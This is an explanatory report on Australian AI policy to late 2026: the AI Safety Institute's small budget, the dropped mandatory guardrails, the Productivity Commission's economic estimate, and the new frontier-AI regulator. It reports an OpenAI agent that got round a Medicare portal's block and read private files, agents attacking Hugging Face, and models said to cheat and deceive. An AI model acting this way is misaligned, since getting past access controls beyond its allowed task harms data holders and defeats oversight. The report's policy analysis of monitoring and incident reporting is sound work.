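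Failure First argued earlier in 2026 that Australia had come to rely almost entirely on Britain for international cooperation, because the Trump administration had given the American institute a more commercial role. Australia's agreement with Britain fits that view, but the one it signed with Canada the same month reduces that reliance.

### How small is the budget?

Treasury's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, the December budget update, gives the Institute $29.8 million over four financial years (July to June): $3.6 million in 2025–26, $10.5 million in 2026–27, $7.8 million in 2027–28 and $8.0 million in 2028–29. Because of rounding, these amounts add up to $29.9 million, the total that several commentators used. From 2029–30, the Institute is to receive $7.9 million a year.

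Funding averages $7.45 million a year over the first four years (29.8 ÷ 4), slightly below the minimum Good Ancestors requested in January 2025. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, including office costs, that would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

According to Australians for AI Safety, the British institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At two Australian dollars to the pound, that budget is $132 million, almost 18 times the Australian institute's yearly average. Kimberlee Weatherall, the law professor who helped organize the Australian AI Safety Forum, said the Singaporean institute has about $11 million a year and the Canadian one about $50 million over five years. The table shows these budgets as yearly amounts, alongside rounded populations.

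| Country | Yearly budget (A$ million) | Population (million) | A$ per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7.5 | 28 | 0.27 |
| Canada | 10 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Singapore | 11 | 6 | 1.83 |
| United Kingdom | 132 | 69 | 1.91 |

Australia's total budget is the smallest of the four. It isn't unusually low for a middle power, since Australia spends slightly more per person than Canada. But the total matters more than spending per person for what the Institute can do, because a difficult test costs about the same in a small country as in a large one.

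### What 139 professionals wanted from it

Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals while the government was planning the Institute, and published the results in January 2026. It asked them what the Institute should do, and what would attract people like them to work there or put them off.

Cyber Daily reported that the most popular reason to join was strong international connections, which 67.9% of respondents chose. Respondents also liked the idea of a clear mandate to identify and address catastrophic risks. But asked about the Institute's overall mission, 58.2% wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias, while 30.6% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks and 11.2% on the broader problems. None of these percentages matches a whole number of people out of 139, so some respondents probably skipped questions.

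Respondents suggested several areas of work, including tests of advanced models, controls on AI hardware and the danger that AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One thought that Australia's experience with quarantine and agricultural diseases would help it test models for biological risks.

Ninety per cent of respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, and more than half said the same about a budget below $10 million a year. Failure First reports that 77 per cent recommended at least $25 million a year for the Institute and more than half suggested over $50 million. The government had by then announced less than a third of that $25 million. The Institute's budget exceeds $10 million only in 2026–27.

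These answers are useful evidence about recruitment, because the respondents were the kind of people the Institute hoped to hire. They are weaker evidence about how much public money it should get. People in a small field stand to gain from a large new employer, and Good Ancestors had campaigned for the Institute. The respondents also didn't have to weigh the Institute against other uses of the money, as a treasurer must. Some people with the right experience took jobs there despite the budget, which suggests some of the stated deal-breakers weren't final.

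### Charlton's speech and the argument over resources

At the Australian AI Safety Forum in July 2026, Charlton gave the fullest public account of the Institute's work. He said powerful models were "already doing things their creators never intended: cheating, deceiving, going their own way". He called the Institute "a national testing capability" and explained its three goals. Conroy told the same forum that the Institute would deal with both frontier risks and harms already affecting Australians, especially marginalized people.

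Weatherall welcomed the Institute as a critical step but doubted that its budget was large enough for the speed of AI development and the range of problems. Speakers' proposals for much more money had strong support at the forum. Weatherall noted that OpenAI alone had spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. This comparison overstates the gap, because a tester doesn't have to pay to train the model. Her comparison with foreign institutes is more useful because they do the same kind of work.

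Besides criticising the funding, Weatherall wanted the government to legislate a digital duty of care, help people who lack access to digital services and secure computing power for public-interest research. Parliament passed the duty of care four months later, but it applies to online services and doesn't replace the Institute's testing of models.

Henry Fraser, a legal researcher at Queensland University of Technology, argued in IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* that the Institute needed a clearer remit, greater independence and stronger powers as well as more money. He also thought the government had failed to explain how the Institute would work with the new Office of AI. According to Fraser, the government had scrapped a planned panel of outside AI experts in February after spending 15 months and $200,000 on it. That left ministers more dependent on advice from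 inside the public service.

Independence could matter when a test result is inconvenient. The Institute is in a department that wants companies to adopt AI and invest in Australian data centres. If it found a serious flaw in a model whose developer was negotiating such an investment, its staff would have to raise the problem with the department that wanted the deal. A separate agency with a legal duty to publish its findings would be harder to silence, but would take longer to create and might have less contact with ministers.

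The independent MP Kate Chaney had already proposed a much larger budget. In April, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026) argued that up to $100 million a year could make Australia a world leader in AI safety. She compared this with the federal budget of $735 billion, of which it would be about 0.014%. Almost any programme looks cheap next to the whole budget, so her case depends on whether the extra money would produce an industry or prevent serious harm.

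The closest the government has come to a reply on resources is Ayres's promise at the launch, before the amount was public, that the Institute would have enough money "to do its job properly". That job grew in November 2026, when the government announced a separate regulator for frontier AI and officials said the Institute would carry out the independent safety assessments of models, according to Information Age. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Later that month, the Joint Select Committee recommended more funding for the Institute, as Piper Alderman reported.

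More money would pay for staff and computing, but British experience suggests that it wouldn't secure access to models. The British institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wanted a separate regulator to have legal powers to obtain access and the institute to supply technical evidence. Australia's proposed rules divide the work similarly. If Parliament passes them, the Australian institute could have a stronger claim to test a company's models than its far richer British counterpart. However, under the December 2025 budget figures, the Australian institute's funding would fall by about a quarter in July 2027.

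## Why did Australia drop its plan for AI-specific law in 2025?

A week after announcing the AI Safety Institute, the government dropped its plan for binding rules on high-risk AI. The most likely reason is that its new ministers wanted AI to make the economy more productive and agreed with business groups and the Productivity Commission that Australia should rely on existing laws first. Unions, legal scholars and AI safety groups had argued against waiting.

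### What the government proposed in 2024

The proposals paper that Ed Husic released on 5 September 2024 set out ten duties, the mandatory guardrails, for organizations that develop or use high-risk AI. The temporary AI Expert Group led the work, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). As the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary* lists them, the guardrails would have required organizations to:

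1. publish a process that makes people accountable for complying with the law;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and monitor systems in use;
5. make sure a person can control the system or intervene;
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, AI-generated content and when they are dealing with AI;
7. let people challenge how AI has affected them;
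8. share information about data, models and systems with other organizations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. assess and certify their own compliance.

The government released a voluntary standard at the same time. Its ten items were almost the same, but the tenth was to consult the people affected rather than to certify compliance.

An organization would have decided whether a use of AI was high-risk by considering possible harm to people's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups such as cultural communities, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would also have weighed how severe and widespread the harm could be. The government asked whether a list of high-risk uses would work better. A list is easier for a business to follow, but it leaves out uses that nobody foresaw.

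General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write a birthday message or help assess a loan. The government suggested treating every such model above a technical threshold as high-risk, but didn't say what the threshold would be. In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of a later inquiry, the Productivity Commission objected that this could cover common tools like ChatGPT. In its *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia also asked for more clarity about what counted as general-purpose AI.

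Parliament could put the guardrails into law by adding them to existing laws where needed, passing a framework law that adapted existing laws across the economy, or passing a separate AI Act. In November 2024, the Senate committee on adopting AI called for a dedicated law. Such a law could cover uses of AI that no existing regulator covered, but banks and other closely regulated businesses might have had to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

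Even supporters of the plan doubted its design. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the charity Good Ancestors backed the government's broad direction and thought that some duties, such as managing foreseeable risks, could make a real difference at leading AI companies. But it warned that applying one set of duties to all models, developers and users would regulate some too heavily, others too lightly, or both. A duty strict enough for OpenAI could overwhelm a small recruitment agency, while one that the agency could manage would require very little of OpenAI. The four-week consultation was also too short for Good Ancestors to coordinate a response from Australians for AI Safety.

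### A faulty hiring tool under both approaches

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants and gives low scores to anyone with a gap in their work history. Women who took time off to raise children rarely get an interview.

Existing law covers this. The Sex Discrimination Act prohibits unreasonable requirements that disadvantage women, whether a manager or a computer applies them. A rejected applicant could complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission and, if that failed, go to court. But she would first have to suspect the software and then show how it treated women as a group. The employer may not know how the software works, and the developer may be overseas. The Productivity Commission acknowledged that AI can obscure who is responsible for a harm and make its cause harder to prove.

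Under the guardrails, the software would probably have counted as high-risk because it could harm applicants' rights. Its developer would have had to test it and give the employer information about its data and design. The employer would have had to tell applicants about it, let them challenge the result, keep records and make sure a person could overrule it. Someone might well have noticed the problem before the software disadvantaged many women, and a woman it did disadvantage would have had evidence for her complaint. But she would still have needed discrimination law to win compensation, and an employer with fair software would have had to meet the same requirements.

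Parliament has since provided a small part of what the guardrails offered. The Australian Government says that from 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act requires organizations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they largely automate, if those decisions affect people's rights or interests. The applicant could then find out that the employer automates its hiring decisions, but not that the software is unfair. Most businesses with a turnover below $3 million are exempt from the act.

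### Where the $116 billion came from

In December 2024, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission to recommend reforms that would raise productivity. Husic's proposal was mainly about preventing harm, but the commission's main task was to find ways to help the economy grow. The commission published an interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* in August 2025.

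The commission's best-known estimate was that AI could add $116 billion to the economy. It adapted a much lower estimate by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, who had multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the productivity gain in that activity. The commission used the same method with more optimistic numbers.

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
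|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain for the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu took his 23% from a study that used 2022 computing prices and covered only software that interprets images. The commission thought AI would be profitable for far more tasks, because prices are falling quickly and firms can buy ready-made tools. It reached an average of 70% by assuming that half of firms' AI use would involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half ready-made ones, profitable for 90%.

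To estimate the productivity gain, Acemoglu and the commission both started with a 21.5% saving in labour. Acemoglu multiplied this by labour's share of income in the affected industries, about 53.5%, to get 11.5%. The commission assumed that AI would also save capital in half of cases, since a programmer who works faster also gets more out of a laptop and an office. It averaged the full 21.5% for those cases with about 11.4% for the others to get 16.4%.

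These gains are in multifactor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital combined. To convert 2.3% into a rise in total output, the commission divided it by labour's share of income, 0.53, and got 4.3%. On Australia's annual output of $2.67 trillion, that rise would be $116 billion, or about $4,400 per person. The $116 billion is the increase in one year's output once the gains had arrived, not a total for the decade.

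The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The University of Technology Sydney's *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out that Acemoglu was much less optimistic. The commission calculated that a gain of 0.5%, close to his estimate, would be worth only about $26 billion. But most of the other studies the commission reviewed predicted larger gains than its own estimate of 2.3%.

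A bigger problem for the argument against the guardrails is that $116 billion is an estimate of the value of AI, not of dropping the guardrails. The commission acknowledged that it couldn't directly estimate the effect of AI policy. By its method, the guardrails would have cost about $8 billion a year if they had reduced the share of activity affected by AI from 14% to 13%, and added about as much if they had raised it to 15% by making people trust AI more.

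### Would the guardrails have slowed the use of AI?

Much of the commission's evidence that the guardrails might discourage innovation came from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. After it took effect, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American firms, technology investment fell by 24%, and the number of new apps halved. These results suggest that a broad law can discourage innovation, but most of the studies covered only the short term. The European law also applies to personal data in almost every kind of business, while the guardrails would have covered only some uses of AI and the more powerful general-purpose models.

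Businesses also told the commission that uncertainty about the guardrails was itself a problem. The Australian Information Industry Association said a "wait-and-see" effect was holding back investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know when the rules would come and who in the supply chain would be liable.

The government could have ended that uncertainty by either passing the rules or dropping them. In the Human Technology Institute's *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025), the UTS-based institute and the research institute e61 argued that firms need credible, lasting signals from government before they invest in AI. The commission answered this kind of argument by saying that a new law also creates uncertainty, because the courts may have to test it and it may overlap with other laws. That is true of any new law, but dropping the guardrails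 didn't give businesses lasting certainty either, since the government returned to binding rules for frontier AI within a year.

### Should existing laws come first?

The commission preferred technology-neutral laws, which prohibit a harm whatever tool causes it. It argued that the law should stop employers from discriminating against job applicants, not just from using AI to do so. A law that covered only AI would leave loopholes for other methods and give businesses a reason to avoid AI even where it was no riskier. A 2024 law on deepfakes takes the commission's preferred approach by prohibiting the sharing of sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.

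The commission thought that few of AI's risks were entirely new, so regulators should first look for gaps in the laws they already enforce. For each use of AI, they would ask how much it adds to the risk of harm, whether the law covers that risk, and what to change if it doesn't. The commission described four kinds of gap:

- **AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common.** Parliament could pass a technology-neutral law, as it did for deepfakes.
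- **The law covers the harm but may not apply to AI.** For example, the Treasury found that consumer law might need a clearer definition of "manufacturer" to cover companies in the AI supply chain.
- **The law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely.** The government could enforce the law better or raise the penalties.
- **The law applies, but it is hard to establish who is liable.** The commission thought that the remedy would vary from case to case.

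The hiring software mainly illustrates the liability problem. A technology-neutral remedy could require every employer to tell rejected applicants how it scored them, whether software or a manager did the scoring.

In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), the Gradient Institute replied that this approach could suit ordinary AI, such as credit-scoring models, but not the most advanced systems. It observed that the recommendations would read just as well if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport. It gave three reasons why advanced AI is different. Its abilities change at an unpredictable pace, so a review may be out of date by the time regulators finish it. One model has many uses, including some nobody foresees, so a review of individual uses will miss some of the risks. And even developers understand little about how their models work, so regulators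 can hardly be expected to assess them reliably.

This is a strong objection to relying on gap analyses for frontier AI, but it also weakens the case for detailed guardrails. A regulator that can't assess a model will struggle to judge whether its developer has tested it properly. Gradient itself said the most urgent step was to build up the government's scientific expertise, not necessarily to impose broad rules immediately.

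Legal scholars had objected to existing law on different grounds. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), including José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, argued that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose, and said the government agreed. Their point about enforcement is the harder one for the commission to answer, because the discrimination law in the hiring example is adequate on paper, and a review that looked only for missing laws could conclude that nothing needed fixing. Researchers at ADM+S similarly told the commission in 2025 that AI systems are so opaque, and involve so many companies, that existing laws are "extremely difficult" to apply without an overarching AI law. The commission replied that this isn't true of every law.

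The Human Technology Institute suggested a compromise in which the government would do a quick gap analysis while continuing to develop the guardrails. The commission rejected this because officials who wrote guardrails before finishing the reviews couldn't know how the two would fit together. But the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the medicines regulator, had compared its own law with the proposed guardrails during its review, which suggests officials could have done both at once.

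### AI-specific rules as a last resort

If gaps remained after all this, the commission would consider AI-specific rules. In August 2025 it limited them to cases where the government couldn't adapt existing laws and technology-neutral rules weren't feasible. In December it also accepted them where technology-neutral rules were feasible but couldn't reduce the risk enough. Its example was cars, which must meet Australian design rules before anyone can import them because the government decided that general laws couldn't protect people well enough from dangerous defects. Advocates of an AI Act could use the same example, since a defective frontier model could also harm many people before a court heard the first case.

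The commission advised the government in August to pause the guardrails until the gap analyses were complete. It thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance but objected to making them compulsory. It said they did not account for existing laws that might already control the risk, and could treat every general-purpose model above an unknown threshold as dangerous. It also objected that they regulated procedures, such as testing and record-keeping, instead of preventing harm directly.

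The objection to regulating procedures is partly right, because a company can complete all the required paperwork and still sell biased software. But penalties for bad outcomes usually come after the harm, when a court can still compensate a rejected job applicant but could not remedy a disaster that killed thousands of people. For catastrophic risks, only rules about what developers must do beforehand can work in time.

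Gradient also said the pause made sense only if waiting was safe. In *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025), Digital Rights Watch accused the commission of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype". That is unfair to the commission's economic estimate, which was lower than most of those it reviewed. But the commission did work out the benefits of AI in detail without ever estimating the cost of delaying protection.

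Good Ancestors and the commission also disagreed about whether Australia should set its own AI standards. The commission noted that Australia imports much of its AI, and argued that it should follow international standards instead. No single standard existed, because countries and American states with broad AI laws accounted for only 35% of the output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and those with no AI law for 49%. Good Ancestors wanted Australia to be "courageous" and write rules that would change how companies behave worldwide. The commission's position is more realistic for a law that only Australia has, because a company could respond by withholding its product from Australia, so Good Ancestors' plan depends on other countries adopting similar rules.

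### What the business groups wanted

When the government proposed the guardrails in September 2024, the Tech Council called the voluntary standard and the proposals paper "crucial steps" and supported mandatory, risk-based safeguards. A year later, in its submission to the Productivity Commission's inquiry, it favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete.

This was a smaller change than it seems. In 2024 the council had already preferred options that used established regulators, and had asked who would decide whether a system was high-risk and how the government would enforce the rules. It also issued its statement before its members had discussed the details, as its AI working group didn't meet to give feedback until 10 September. The commission's plan then let the council support regulation in principle, through the regulators it already preferred, without accepting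 new duties soon. The delay also suited members that would have had to comply with the rules.

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, took the same position on delay in 2025. When unions sought stronger rights for workers to be consulted about AI in 2024, the council argued that existing workplace law was adequate.

Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retail group Wesfarmers also wanted to delay mandatory rules. The commission listed ten participants who favoured delay and 14 who opposed it, including the Australian Council of Trade Unions, Good Ancestors and Digital Rights Watch. Three others, including the Law Council of Australia, liked the gap analyses but had reservations about a pause. The Law Council had earlier praised the proposals paper as "thoughtfully prepared" in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024). If business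 groups influenced the decision, it was probably because their argument suited a government looking for economic growth.

### The National AI Plan

When the commission published its interim advice, the government was still preparing to regulate AI, possibly through an AI Act and bans on the riskiest uses, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. Four months later, on 2 December 2025, the government released a plan that relied on existing laws. The commission didn't release its final report until 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, so only the interim advice is likely to have had much influence on the plan.

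The timing is consistent with this advice having changed ministers' minds, but they were probably already open to it. Husic had lost his portfolio in May, and Chalmers had begun looking for productivity reforms five months before that. An AI Act also risked a trade dispute with the United States, as Greg Sadler had pointed out in April.

The government also changed how it described the law. In 2024 it recognized that the regulatory system wasn't fit to deal with AI's distinct risks (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources called Australia's existing laws "strong" and "largely technology-neutral". Parliament had passed some reforms in between, including changes to the Privacy Act, but none that would explain such a different judgement.

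Under the plan, each regulator deals with AI in its own field and reports gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute. The government also planned further restrictions on apps that make fake nude images, and was considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias, which could help the job applicant in the earlier example. Relying on existing regulators works best where one of them is clearly responsible, and less well for general-purpose models. The experts Good Ancestors consulted in 2025 had found that no regulator was responsible for some of those models' risks.

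The government didn't adopt all of the commission's advice. It said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation, and it never promised to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort, which left ministers free to introduce them later. The commission was still asking for that promise in its final report.

The government also gave up a source of outside advice in February 2026, when it scrapped the planned expert panel that Henry Fraser described. Work on the panel must have begun around November 2024, when the guardrails were still government policy. The cancellation came too late to explain the decision to drop them. Under the National AI Plan, the Institute was to seek views from unions, businesses and researchers, but its staff work for the department that wrote the plan.

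The government did not respond to the Senate committee's call for a dedicated law until 1 April 2026. It grouped the committee's recommendations into seven themes and cited them only by number, without accepting or rejecting any individually. On regulation, it repeated that existing laws would remain "the foundation" and said that the Institute "will not be a regulator". Seven months later, the government announced that frontier AI would have a regulator.

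## Why did the government return to binding rules in 2026?

The government returned to binding rules in two stages, for different reasons. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislated AI standards, mainly to control data centres and protect creative work. In September he learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website, and in November he extended the planned standards to the safety of frontier AI, with a regulator to enforce them. By early December the government still hadn't introduced a bill.

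### Lost access in June and a speech in July

In June 2026, the United States briefly restricted the most advanced AI models to its own nationals, so Australian researchers couldn't use them. According to Piper Alderman, witnesses later told the Joint Select Committee that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions could affect Australia's access to AI, even when the supplier was based in a closely allied country.

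Albanese didn't mention the restriction when he spoke at the University of Sydney on 15 July, but dependence on other countries was one of his main themes. Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, warned that a country "always dependent on someone else, somewhere else" would always be vulnerable. He wanted companies to develop AI in Australia, on Australian terms. He argued that Australia could set conditions because AI companies need land, energy and computing power, but that it had to do so before they built their data centres.

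He therefore announced the Australian AI Standards, which would make the government's existing expectations for large data centres compulsory. Operators would have to:

- underwrite new power supplies and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid;
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out;
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

Albanese, Ayres and Charlton added in their media release *AI in Australia's interests* that data centres would have to cut their power use when the grid needed it.

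Albanese also promised that writers, musicians, artists and journalists would keep control of their work, including its price. He called anything less "theft". He continued to rule out a text-and-data-mining exception, although the government was still consulting on whether creators needed new legislation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

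Albanese said very little in the speech about the risks that AI safety advocates had focused on. He didn't mention the AI Safety Institute or model testing. He said no government could "press pause" on AI, and that his own didn't aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". The media release listed safety among the requirements companies would have to meet, but didn't explain what safety meant.

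The Office of AI started work in Albanese's department that day. Albanese said that AI now involved every minister, and that earlier governments had similarly coordinated their approach to civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. He planned to seek the agreement of state and territory leaders in August and bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027.

The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described the speech as a significant shift away from voluntary measures. Environmental groups wanted the government to go further and stop approving data centres until binding rules were in place. Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace complained that the prime minister was "rolling out the red carpet" for data centres that he wouldn't regulate until at least 2027, SBS reported.

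### The consumer safety priorities

Less than a week after the speech, six ministers published a list of safety priorities, Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They promised to:

1. legislate a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their services to prevent harm;
2. consult on a second round of privacy reform;
3. discuss AI safety at work in a forum with employers and unions;
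4. examine whether consumer law can deal with surveillance pricing, in which shops use personal data to set prices, and with AI agents that shop for people;
5. develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

The ministers promised to legislate only the duty of care. The other items were plans to consult, discuss, examine or develop something. All five concern AI in ordinary use. On frontier models, the ministers pointed only to work the Institute was already doing. By the end of July, the government had announced binding rules for data centres but hadn't set out any duty to test frontier models or report what the models did.

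### Ninety-two days from breach to prime minister

By then, an OpenAI agent had already breached a Medicare portal. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching spending on medicine early on 19 June, Australian time. It tried and failed to get private data from a health statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up aggregated figures. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block and read both public and private files.

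OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, but the government was angry about how long it took to find out.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in Parliament in November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. It took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office:

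| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hadn't yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but hadn't told the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Officials had the message but hadn't told the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company may have known slightly earlier. It eventually sent a warning by email at 2:42 a.m., to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first read it almost 36 hours later.

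The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence. The agency rated the impact as low, and a briefing for its minister, Katy Gallagher, stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. On 19 September one of Gallagher's staff asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. It hadn't, although the Institute was the government's centre of expertise on how such models behave. The government announced a regulator less than eight weeks after the briefing.

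A law requiring companies to report incidents soon after discovering them would mainly shorten the 29-day delay. With a 72-hour deadline, for example, the government would have heard by about 15 August. OpenAI could have met such a deadline. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Joint Select Committee on 6 October that the company had since alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

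The 54 days are a harder problem. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a reporting duty works well only if companies also have to look for incidents. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use.

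### The committee's letter

Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. The opposition claimed credit for the idea in its statement *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026). A petition on the campaign website GetUp complained that the two major parties dominated the committee and that the public had only 16 working days to comment on 14 terms of reference. The petitioner suspected that the parties had already agreed on the findings. The Medicare breach became public ten days after submissions closed, so any such agreement could not have included a response to it.

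Jo Briskey, the committee's Labor chair, and Jonno Duniam, its most senior Liberal, sent Albanese their early advice on 12 October. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, relaying an ABC News report, listed the main points. The committee wanted independent experts to have access to leading AI companies' systems and tell the government about risks and incidents. It wanted frontier developers to track incidents involving models and agents they deploy in Australia, and report them by clear deadlines. It also wanted the government to immediately review how it protects its own data, and someone to monitor the risk that people would use AI to develop biological weapons.

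One senator worried that the government had interfered with the letter before the committee sent it, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The duties that the government announced in November closely matched the letter, but if ministers had helped to shape it, part of that match would reflect the government's own views rather than the committee's influence.

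### The review and the announcement of 10 November

Albanese had set up a taskforce in September to review the breach. On 10 November the government published the taskforce's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it kept the full report secret for national security reasons. Marles said one of the main recommendations was to engage with frontier companies (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

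The review also recommended compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, with some protection from penalties for companies that reported promptly. It proposed a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

Hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. The new offence would avoid that difficulty by depending on the precautions the company took. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But the review recommended only that agencies consider options for changing the criminal law, so the government accepted the recommendation without promising to create the offence.

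OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law, while the Associated Press said it was unclear whether it had (*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, Boston 25 News). Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked him.

At the same press conference, he announced the regulator and the duties for frontier companies. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which summarizes The Guardian's report, lists six. Companies would have to:

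1. **Keep security controls in place while developing a model and after releasing it.** The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one, so a duty that began on the day of release wouldn't have covered it.
2. **Identify and manage serious risks.** This would require a company to look for dangers before anyone has been harmed.
3. **Notify the government rapidly of incidents.** These would include "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as well as cyber attacks.
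4. **Allow independent evaluation of their models.** The Institute can currently test unreleased models only if a company agrees.
5. **Publish their safety frameworks.** Outsiders could then compare what a company had promised with what it did.
6. **Respond to updated standards and rules.** The government could probably raise its requirements without passing a new act each time, which was also the aim of the AI Act that Good Ancestors described to Andrew Charlton's office in 2025.

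The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breached their safety and security duties, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age. Officials said the Institute would do the testing. Because the regulator would issue the fines, the Institute's staff could keep a cooperative relationship with companies, but a company that expected a fine might still be guarded with the testers.

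### What evaluators would be allowed to see

The Joint Select Committee published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, in late November. It recommended that evaluators work inside frontier companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. This recommendation, one of 46, could matter more than any fine.

An evaluator with an employee's access might see unreleased models, internal test results and staff discussions of what went wrong, which someone testing only the public version of a model would not. In the OpenAI case, such an evaluator could have learned of the breach in August, when the security team wrote it down, and told the Australian government then. But they probably would not have found it in June, because OpenAI's own staff had missed it among billions of runs.

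This kind of access requires staff. If the Institute can afford about 30 specialists, placing two in each of five companies would take a third of them, and most of those companies are in the United States. Sharing the work through the international network of safety institutes, as the committee suggested, would save money, but Australia would rely on what a foreign institute was able and willing to pass on.

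The government has announced "independent evaluation" but hasn't said whether this means embedded evaluators. Under a weak version of the duty, a company could comply by giving the Institute a nearly finished model for a few days before release.

The committee also recommended limiting how regulators can use incident reports. If the law required a company to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity, regulators couldn't use that information to penalize it. They could still investigate independently and penalize it based on what they found. The limit is meant to stop lawyers from advising companies to stay silent, but it would let some companies escape punishment, especially in cases like the Medicare breach, where the government knew only because the company reported it.

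### Infrastructure, copyright and a dissent

Much of the final report covered other subjects. The committee proposed licences for AI infrastructure such as large data centres, but left open who would issue them and how they would fit with planning approvals. It also asked the government to consider how chatbots that give legal or financial advice should relate to regulated professions.

On copyright, the committee wanted AI companies that train models in Australia to pay for Australian content, with strong penalties for those that don't. Companies would have to negotiate a commercial deal where they could easily identify and contact the rights holder. The committee didn't expressly recommend that companies get permission first, but Senator Pocock argued in a dissenting report that they should have to. Pocock also opposed "opt-out" schemes, which let companies use a work unless its owner objects,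 and wanted no changes to copyright law for three years while the government enforced the existing protections.

### What the government hasn't decided

Four months after Albanese promised standards and a few weeks after he extended them to frontier AI, the most important details were still missing.

One open question is which companies the duties would cover, since the government's definition of frontier AI gives no threshold. A threshold based on computing power would be fairly easy to check but could miss a small, efficient model with dangerous abilities, while one based on revenue could miss a new company with few customers.

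The size of the fines and the deadline for reporting incidents are also undecided. A fine that would ruin a start-up might make no difference to OpenAI. The government could threaten to exclude a company from the Australian market, but that would also punish the Australians who use its products.
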